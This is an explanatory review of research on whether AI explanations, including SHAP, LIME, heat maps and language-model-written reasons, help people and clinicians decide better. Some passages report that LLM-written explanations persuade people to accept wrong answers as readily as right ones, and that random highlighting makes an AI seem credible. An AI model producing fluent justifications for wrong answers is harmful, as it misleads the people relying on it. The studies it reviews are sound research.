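The usual kinds of explanation are calculated from the patient's data, *x*, and the model's prediction, *ŷ*. Hullman, Guo and Ustun prove in their Proposition 1 that, for such an explanation *z*, the best score anyone could achieve with *x*, *ŷ* and *z* equals the best score with *x* and *ŷ* alone.

The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one piece of evidence from another without knowing the true state, the new piece can't support better decisions than the original. An ideal reasoner with *x* and *ŷ* can calculate *z*, so receiving *z* doesn't improve the reasoner's decisions. It doesn't make them worse either, because the reasoner can ignore it.

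The invented ward score shows why this must be true. Every patient with the same readings as the Michigan patient scores 69, and SHAP always credits 21 of those points to saturation. Some of these patients will deteriorate and others won't, but the explanation can't help anyone tell which, because it is the same for all of them. LIME might give two of them different explanations because it picks its variants at random, but the difference would have nothing to do with which patient is sicker.

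The proposition is less damaging to explanations than it sounds. The model calculates its prediction from the patient's data, so by the same proof the prediction is also worthless to an ideal reasoner who has the data, yet nobody concludes that predictions are useless. The ideal reasoner can do any calculation instantly and already knows how often every combination of readings goes with disease, which is what developers train models to estimate. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a similar point about codes. Decrypting an intercepted message adds no information, but a reader with limited computing power can use the message only afterwards. In that sense, computation can "create usable information".

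The proposition does establish that if a doctor has all the model's inputs and its prediction, such an explanation can help her only by easing some limitation of hers. Hullman, Guo and Ustun want anyone who proposes an explanation method to say how they expect people to use it, and they describe two kinds of limitation it might address. A doctor may have only a vague idea of what the readings mean, in which case a list of the top inputs might make the pattern easier to see. Or she may understand the readings but choose badly under pressure, in which case comparing the model's reasons with her own might help her decide whether to rely on this particular prediction.

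Both doctors need to know something about medicine already. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Once people have seen a model's prediction, an explanation that comes only from the model can't help them judge whether the prediction is right unless they know something about the task. The proof assumes that the prediction already makes the best use of what the model has learned. They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but can't judge whether the association is correct.

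People's knowledge can also mislead them. In work on fake hotel reviews, one model relied on the word "Chicago". The word was a real clue because the fake reviews came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street. Most readers would dismiss the word as irrelevant, and a reader who rejected predictions because of it would have made more mistakes.

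### Missing inputs and decisions about the model

The proposition applies only to a reader who has everything that went into the explanation. A doctor who sees only the score from Epic's index, for example, may not know most of the index's inputs.

Suppose the alert in the biopsy example goes off for the high-risk group and also for another 10% of patients, who are all healthy but had contaminated blood samples. A doctor who sees only the alert does best by biopsying everyone it flags, which scores 0.57. If an explanation shows her which alerts come from an odd blood result, and she knows what contamination looks like, she can leave those patients out and score 0.62. The explanation would raise even an ideal reasoner's score by 0.05, because it contains information that the alert alone does not. Showing the doctor the blood results directly would raise her score by the same amount.

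A doctor may also know things that the model does not, such as that the patient has become confused. The best score possible from the model's inputs alone is then too low a ceiling. Hullman, Guo and Ustun check for this by testing whether people's decisions improve on what an ideal reasoner could do with the model's inputs. If so, they use the combined score as the ceiling. They add that telling the doctor how often the model is right could help her more than a detailed explanation, if it led her to rely more on what only she knows.

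For an engineer or auditor, the uncertain state is usually a fact about the model. Two models might both give the Michigan patient a score of 69, one because of the vital signs and the other because of the patient's ID number. The patient's data and score would be the same in both cases, but an attribution might reveal the difference. The explanation depends on the model as well as on *x* and *ŷ*, so the proof does not apply. Hullman's post extends the ceiling to the audit for toxic training data, but the ceiling holds there only if the auditor already has the whole model and unlimited time to analyse it.

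The revised paper also treats this kind of work as a decision problem. In debugging, the action is the repaired model and the score is its accuracy on new cases. In auditing, the action is to name the bias in the training data, and the auditor scores 1 for a correct answer. Chen and colleagues explain why debugging is a favourable case for explanations. Developers, unlike the ward doctor, usually know the correct answers for the cases they are examining, so whatever helps them understand the model also helps them understand its mistakes.

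### Poor substitutes for measuring decisions

Experiments with real decisions are expensive, so researchers often measure something easier, such as whether an explanation is faithful, whether people like it or whether it helps them predict the model's output.

Faithfulness is a poor guide to whether an explanation improved a decision, because someone can receive a correct account of a model and be unable to use it, as with the alien's explanation. In the hotel review experiment, cue words from an imperfect imitation of BERT had a clearer lasting benefit than the linear model's exact weights. Orgad and colleagues accordingly treat understandability as a separate requirement from faithfulness.

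Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people's preferences and their success at predicting an AI match how well they decide. They showed online participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 questions correctly. The explanation for its answers was either four photographs of meals it had supposedly classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

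In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and guessed what the AI would answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no AI. Each person who got explanations saw similar meals for half the questions and ingredient lists for the other half.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
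|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| People who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When the AI was right, people did about equally well whether the explanation showed similar meals (78%) or listed ingredients (81%), and the difference could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, they did much better with similar meals, yet most of them preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. A designer who went by preference would therefore have chosen the explanation that left people worse at catching errors. Asking people to guess the AI's answer was no better as a test, because their performance did not differ between the two kinds of explanation and their preferences were reversed.

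Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results reversed because people who have to guess an AI's answer must study the explanation, while people judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up study was consistent with this account. Eleven people judged meals while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, and eight preferred similar meals as explanations, as people had in the guessing task.

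The experiment also gives a rough estimate of the explanations' behavioural value. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with answers and explanations. The six-point gain from explanations is encouraging but tentative. Only 19 people saw the answers alone, and the statistical test seems to have treated all 2,016 answers from the 84 people who had the AI as independent, which exaggerates how certain the result is. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the meals would have been right 75% of the time.

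### Studies that never explained the scoring

Even an experiment with real decisions can be hard to interpret if participants don't know what counts as a good one. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer that participants were unsure of, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. In only 10 of those 39 did at least one version of the experiment give participants enough information for an ideal reasoner to work out the best choice. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

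One of their invented examples shows how counting correct predictions can penalize good decisions. Participants use an AI that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. They gain 0.5 for booking a punctual flight and lose 1 for booking a delayed one. If they don't book, they lose 0.5 when the flight is punctual and gain 0.8 when it is delayed. Someone who thinks a flight has a 40% chance of delay should therefore not book it, because booking would lose 0.1 on average and declining would gain 0.02. But a researcher who counts correct predictions would usually mark that choice as a mistake, because the flight will probably be on time.

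Researchers can also misjudge people by comparing them with a perfect record. The ideal reasoner in the biopsy example gives needless biopsies to 3% of all patients and misses disease in another 3%, because the available evidence doesn't allow better decisions. If a model had recommended those biopsies, every needless one would be counted as overreliance. Hullman, Kale and Hartline therefore want researchers to compare people's choices with the best they could have made with the information they had.

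When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the cause of a poor score. The doctor who skips a third of the high-risk group may not know how common the disease is, or may not notice the pattern in the test results. She may notice it but think it means a 40% chance of disease instead of 90%. Or she may correctly estimate 90% and still not order the biopsy. Asking her for a probability as well as a decision would help separate these cases. An explanation that draws attention to the pattern might help if she has overlooked it, but would probably help little if she already has the probability right.

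Hullman, Kale and Hartline accept some findings from studies that fall short of their standard. If researchers assign people to groups at random and one group gets more answers right, they can conclude that what that group received made the difference. Buçinca and colleagues paid everyone who judged the meals the same $5, so participants couldn't tell from their pay how much each kind of mistake mattered. The comparison is still good evidence that people caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals than when shown ingredient lists. But it can't show that people who accepted a wrong recommendation reasoned badly, because accepting it may have been the best choice given what they knew.

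## Do people decide better with explanations in controlled experiments?

In controlled experiments, people have on average done only slightly better with a model's advice and an explanation than with the advice alone. Some effects were larger, and several experiments help explain why.

### The average effect

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, because many tested several designs or measured several outcomes. An effect size here is the difference between two average performances, divided by how much performance varies between participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

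People with an AI's help outperformed people working alone (effect size 0.64) but did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Explanations made little difference to either figure. The gain over people working alone was 0.62 with explanations (142 effect sizes) and 0.65 without them (228). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

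Their comparison is indirect, because the experiments with explanations often involved different tasks from those without. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for instance, the average could miss a real benefit. A more direct method is to compare people in the same study who got the same kind of advice with and without an explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), pooled 68 such comparisons with 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is an improvement of just under one point.

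Even this may overstate the benefit. Haag rated the studies for flaws such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the most serious flaws and 0.05 in the soundest ones, which could easily be due to chance. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could also be due to chance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review of only nine articles, also found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

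One newer result looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots. People gained more from working with the AI when it gave an explanation. But the gain was measured against people who had no AI, so it includes the value of the AI's help. The studies with explanations may also have used different tasks or better models. Vaccaro and colleagues examined one characteristic at a time, so they couldn't separate these influences, and they call the finding exploratory.

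Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the average is low because of how researchers design their experiments. They rechecked the 74 papers in the 2024 review to see whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Participants got this feedback in only ten papers. People and the AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone when people got explanations without feedback, but 0.30 better when they got both.

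This is plausible, because people who find out when the AI was wrong can learn which explanations tend to come with its mistakes. But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers could be responsible.

### A model that prices apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied how people use a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that was a weighted sum.

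The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants had a version with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them. If one group made better decisions than another, the presentation must have been the reason.

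In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people with the hidden eight-input model were in theirs, but they didn't follow it more closely. Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary, and on those people would have done better to follow the model, because its predictions were more accurate on average than their final estimates. People with no model gave the least accurate estimates.

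The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a mistake. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers had invented for the test. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model gave better estimates than people with it.

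Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model, which is odd because $350,000 per bathroom should be enough to reveal the problem. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew that a model existed, and those who later saw the weights were no worse at correcting it than those who didn't.

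The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a possible reason. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who saw only the price, but with it the two groups didn't clearly differ. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably overwhelmed people, who then overlooked what was strange about the apartment. The experiment supports this, though it didn't measure where people looked. Designers can also add a warning about unusual inputs without explaining the model.

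These experiments used one simple model and one kind of decision, so they don't show that readable models generally make people worse at catching errors. But the explanation didn't improve people's estimates, even though it was faithful, since the weights were the model, and people demonstrably understood it.

### When random highlighting helps

Two other well-known experiments gave very different results. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. They made people more likely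 to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed both experiments to estimate the behavioural value of each explanation, meaning the difference it made to people's decisions. In the hotel task, people saw either two similar reviews or a heat map that highlighted words. Some of the heat maps came from LIME, but others highlighted words at random.

For the books and beers, one kind of explanation supported only the AI's answer and another supported both possible answers. A third, "adaptive" kind switched between these two, and experts produced a fourth.

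| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| | Random heat map | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | For the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | For both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| | Adaptive | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| | From experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | For the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
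| | For both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| | Adaptive | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| | From experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |

Random heat maps produced about two thirds of the gain on hotel reviews, even though random highlighting carries no information about the model or the review. The gains are large for this field, but they are therefore not strong evidence that people learned something from the highlighted words. The real heat maps may have added about three points more, though the two intervals overlap and the true difference could be smaller or larger.

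Most likely, any highlighting made the AI seem more credible, so people followed it more. That helps when the AI is much better than the person, as it usually is with fake reviews. Suppose the AI is right about 85% of reviews and the person alone is right about 50%. If the person follows the AI on another tenth of the reviews, accuracy rises by 3.5 points, a tenth of the gap between 50% and 85%. Following it on another fifth would produce the whole seven-point gain, even if the person ignored which words were highlighted.

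The same change in behaviour would not improve accuracy on the book and beer reviews, because the person and the AI were almost equally accurate.

Alternatively, the coloured words may have made people read the reviews more carefully. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could look only at the reviews the AI got wrong. People would do worse on those reviews with random highlighting if it made them follow the AI more, but should do no worse if it made them read more carefully.

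Lai and Tan included random heat maps for the same reason that a drug trial gives one group a placebo. Comparing people with and without an explanation measures the effect of everything that comes with the explanation, including the impression that the AI has reasons. That impression may be enough for a manager who only wants staff to follow a good model more often. But creating it with a random heat map would be dishonest, and following the model more often would lead to worse decisions on any cases where the model was worse than the staff.

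### Persuasive whether right or wrong

An explanation can make advice more convincing without helping people tell good advice from bad, and experiments with explanations written by language models often find this. These models can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language led people to follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time compared with 69.9% without explanations. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which people overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

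People's overall score still improved by 2.1 to 3.8 points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. But such a gain requires an AI that is usually right. Changes of the size observed would raise the score by about 3 points if the advice were right in three cases out of four, but lower it by about half a point if the advice were right in only one out of four.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how much an explanation's wording affects decisions. Its 320 online participants received an AI's predictions about census or student records, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI more when the explanation was neutral or mildly persuasive, but were no more accurate. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect on how often people followed the AI, perhaps because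 they found the explanation suspicious.

The format of an explanation also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave people an AI's suggestions for decisions about tutoring. Adding written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, format also affected how many of the AI's errors people caught.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanation tools, including an assistant that people could question about an AI's advice. People with these tools relied too much on the AI, and the paper's analysis suggests that better understanding and greater trust partly explain why. This part of the analysis is correlational, so it can't show that understanding caused the overreliance. In another experiment, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident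 in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

However, people can distinguish to some extent between a model's right and wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered two-option questions, discussed them with the language model GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, slightly below the 75% the model scored alone. They also moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so something in the conversations or in their own knowledge helped them resist wrong answers. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Current models are right more often, and they may also produce more persuasive arguments for their wrong answers.

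### Telling people what they already know

An explanation also adds little when it repeats what a person already knows. A doctor at the Michigan patient's bedside, for example, might already know what is on PICTURE's list.

The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues gives this account some support. For each task, they estimated how well an ideal reasoner could do with different pieces of evidence. In the hotel task, people's own judgements contained only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews, so an explanation could add a lot. In the sentiment task, some explanations were informative on their own. The highlights supporting the AI's answer, for example, contained about half of the useful information in the book reviews. But most explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgements, because people can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a book.

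Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the disappointing result. They recommend first asking a small group to do the task without explanations, then choosing an explanation that supplies what the group missed. This is sensible, but so far they have shown only that their method fits known results. The method also doesn't account for the random heat maps, which supplied nothing that people had missed.

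What people know about a task affects how much the AI's advice helps them, as well as how much the explanation does. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

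Across the experiments in the 2024 review, people and AI together did 0.46 better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations are therefore likely to affect novices and experts differently. A novice may gain just by following the AI more, while an expert gains only by learning when not to follow it.

### The cost of checking

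Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so even someone who could catch an error may decide not to look for it. Overreliance may then be a reasonable choice, and an explanation should reduce it only if it makes checking easier.

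The experiments used mazes in which an AI suggested which exit was correct. In easy mazes, people could find the way out themselves, so explanations made little difference to how often they accepted wrong answers. Hard mazes took much more work to solve, but when an explanation marked the AI's route, people could trace the line and see whether it ran through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, and the benefit depended on how easy they were to follow. Offering people more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as one would expect if they were weighing the effort of checking against the reward for being right.

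This account helps explain the other experiments. A heat map over a hotel review doesn't make it easier to check whether the writer stayed at the hotel, so people must either judge the review themselves or trust the AI's answer. Similarly, the price the model put on a bathroom showed the apartment buyers how it had reached its estimate, but not what someone would actually pay for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

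*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that help people understand how reliable an AI is, such as explanations, from remedies that get people to consider the evidence themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of the second kind in *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

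These designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing people an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

The third apartment experiment fits this result, since people who made their own estimates first were no worse at correcting a model they could read. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or not, so the comparison with their earlier experiments is only suggestive.

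A related idea is to show people the source material behind an AI's answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who felt they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the source material less. The link with explanations was weak (a correlation of 0.26), and it doesn't show which came first. People may have turned to the source material because they already distrusted the AI.

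### Must an explanation let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. A route through a maze does this, and so would the contract passage that answers a legal question. Most feature attributions do not, because knowing which inputs influenced a prediction rarely shows whether the prediction is correct. According to Fok and Weld, this is why people who are given an AI's recommendations with explanations seldom do better than both the AI alone and people working alone.

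Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer. It may instead affect how much weight someone should give to the AI or to their own knowledge. A summary of how often the model is right can do this, even though it is the same for every case and so can't verify any particular answer.

Suppose an AI that screens hotel reviews is right 80% of the time. In half the cases its explanation points to concrete details about the hotel, and in those cases it is right 95% of the time. In the other half it points to common words such as "the", and it is right 65% of the time. A person who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of review would score 85% by following the AI only when the explanation mentions concrete details and relying on her own judgment otherwise. That is better than she or the AI would do alone. The explanations help her decide which answers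 to accept, even though she doesn't verify any of them.

The example shows that verification isn't strictly necessary, but it depends on the person knowing that common words are a bad sign. She might learn this from feedback, which most of the experiments in the 2024 review didn't provide, or from a designer who has studied the model's errors. That designer could instead have the software report a 65% chance of being right and leave out the explanation.

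The heat map results don't settle the dispute. Even random highlighting improved accuracy, though it didn't let anyone verify an answer. But Fok and Weld want to explain why people working with AI so rarely beat both the person alone and the AI alone, and people can't beat a better AI just by following it more often. Their rule is a good practical guide for people who make a decision once and never learn the result, but it is too strict for people who use the same system every day and find out when it was wrong.

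### From crowd workers to professionals

Most of the participants in these experiments were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, paid each person a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, which gave participants little reason to spend time checking a model. Professionals usually have more at stake, though they may also have less time.

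The pooled evidence is mixed on whether crowd workers benefit less than other participants. In the 2024 review, AI assistance improved performance by practically the same amount in both groups, 0.62 among crowd workers and 0.66 among others. The 2026 review of generative AI found that crowd workers benefited less. Both results are for AI assistance as a whole, so they don't show whether explanations in particular affect the two groups differently.

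*AI Knows Best?* compared tutors with online workers from Prolific on the same tutoring decisions. When people saw only the AI's answer, or saw it with highlighted text, the tutors followed wrong suggestions less often than the online workers. But when the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the groups did not differ significantly. Experience seems to have helped the tutors reject wrong suggestions, but perhaps not when the AI gave a plausible argument for them.

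Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for testing whether a format is confusing or makes people accept wrong advice, since people who know the subject may have these problems too. They are a poor guide to how large the effect will be on professionals. An expert may gain less from an explanation because they already know what it says, but may also recognise a bad reason that a novice would accept. Experiments with lay people could therefore either exaggerate or understate the value of explanations at work.

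At least one study with experts found a clear benefit. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made a series of predictions, could hand any of them over to an AI, and were paid according to how well they did. Some of them first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. Those experts became better at judging their own ability, so they handed over more predictions and chose better which ones to hand over. The explanation came before the task and described the whole model, whereas most of the other experiments explained each answer separately.

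## Do explanations change what clinicians do?

Lipton's 2017 essay discusses the claim that a doctor won't accept an answer without knowing why, and researchers have since tested it. In most of their experiments, doctors acted on a model's answer even when it came without an explanation. Adding an explanation usually changed their decisions little, though some kinds of explanation made doctors agree with the model more often.

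### Drug doses with and without reasons

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe treatment for sepsis patients presented on a computer. Each doctor set doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 cases. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the doctor also saw what colleagues had prescribed, the doses an AI recommended, or those doses with a list of the inputs that most influenced them. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses for that patient across conditions.

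The AI's recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without help. Adding an explanation did not increase the AI's influence on these doctors. The fluid dose then shifted by 85 millilitres an hour, and the vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation.

Nobody knows the right dose for most sepsis patients, so the experiment can't show whether any of these shifts were improvements. The explanation could also have helped doctors without changing the average shift, by leading them to follow good recommendations more and poor ones less.

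Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have changed doctors' decisions as much as they were willing to change them, or that a list of inputs was too crude to persuade anyone. Several doctors commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers because a model may be valuable for finding patterns that doctors don't know about, and a faithful explanation of such a pattern will probably look wrong to them.

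The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how they behaved. On average they rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained recommendations more closely. The same group's later eye-tracking study used a different measure of behaviour and also found that usefulness ratings predicted it poorly.

### Can a doctor spot a biased model?

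Explanations might still be worth having if they helped doctors catch a model's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether such a review works.

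The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without a model and six with a model's ratings. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three of those six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

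Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. When the model was biased, the map highlighted something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these maps were obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model.

Two other experiments made a similar comparison. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed each of 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked for three possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely. The physicians then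 saw predictions from an AI that was right about four times in five. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. The rest also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a paragraph of reasons from the language model GPT-4V.

| Clinicians and model | Correct alone | Correct with the model's answer | Correct with answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
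| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Primary care physicians (first diagnosis, written reasons) | 11.5% | about 37% | about 29% |

The biased model lowered the hospital clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them a heat map recovered only about two of those points. Even that recovery could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that heat maps undo more than half of the harm. It does show that they are not a reliable safeguard, because the clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they had with no model.

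"The clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating," Jabbour said of the result. A coloured patch over the ribs shows only that the model used something there. To discount the prediction, a doctor has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age from the bones and then using age as a sign of pneumonia. Comparing error rates by age could reveal the same fault before any doctor used the model, and Jabbour recommends that kind of check.

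Chance could explain both the neurosurgeons' small gain from the saliency map and the primary care physicians' apparent loss from the written reasons. The physicians' figures are for the group that received GPT-4V's paragraph, and that group gained the least. The other kinds of explanation didn't help more than the prediction alone either.

### Were the physicians resilient?

More hopefully, Xu and colleagues think that medical training protected the primary care physicians in their study from the AI's mistakes. The physicians lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw, but members of the public lost much more. The researchers gave 623 members of the public an easier task, telling a melanoma from a harmless mole. Written reasons raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. The prediction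 alone had smaller effects, a gain of 8.6 points and a loss of 14.6.

Training probably helped. The researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, and a larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only on the cases where the AI was right. But wrong suggestions also seldom replaced a right answer, because the physicians working alone put the correct condition first in only about one in nine cases.

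They were also wary of correct advice. A physician who copied every prediction would have been right in about 80% of the cases, but with the AI's help the physicians put the right condition first only about a third of the time. They included it somewhere among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, up from 16% without the AI. Many of them seem to have added the AI's answer to their list without putting it at the top, which limits the harm from wrong predictions but also loses much of the benefit of correct ones.

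The written reasons did have one measurable benefit. Among physicians who saw them, confidence in a diagnosis correlated moderately with whether it was correct (0.49), whereas without the AI it hardly correlated at all (0.08). A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, which might matter more than naming the condition herself. The experiment offered no option to refer, so we don't know whether the physicians would have done this.

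Half the participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two groups. But among physicians who got written reasons, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first. This agrees with the experiments on lay people in which deciding first reduced overreliance, and it suggests that a fluent argument can sway doctors too if they read it before forming a view.

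### Boxes, typical cases and written reasoning

A team led from Johns Hopkins University tested which of two kinds of explanation works better. It gave 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays to diagnose with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six of the eight. One group saw boxes drawn around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the explanations were probably clearer than a real model's.

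When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical example. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With advice that is right three times in four, physicians who see boxes are therefore correct about five percentage points more often overall.

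Physicians who saw the boxes spent less time considering the advice and agreed with it more readily, whether or not it was correct. The researchers call this reliance without verification, and it seems to explain why the boxes worked. The random heat maps over hotel reviews probably had the same effect. The physician experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it shows that the boxes worked better than typical examples, but not that either worked better than advice alone.

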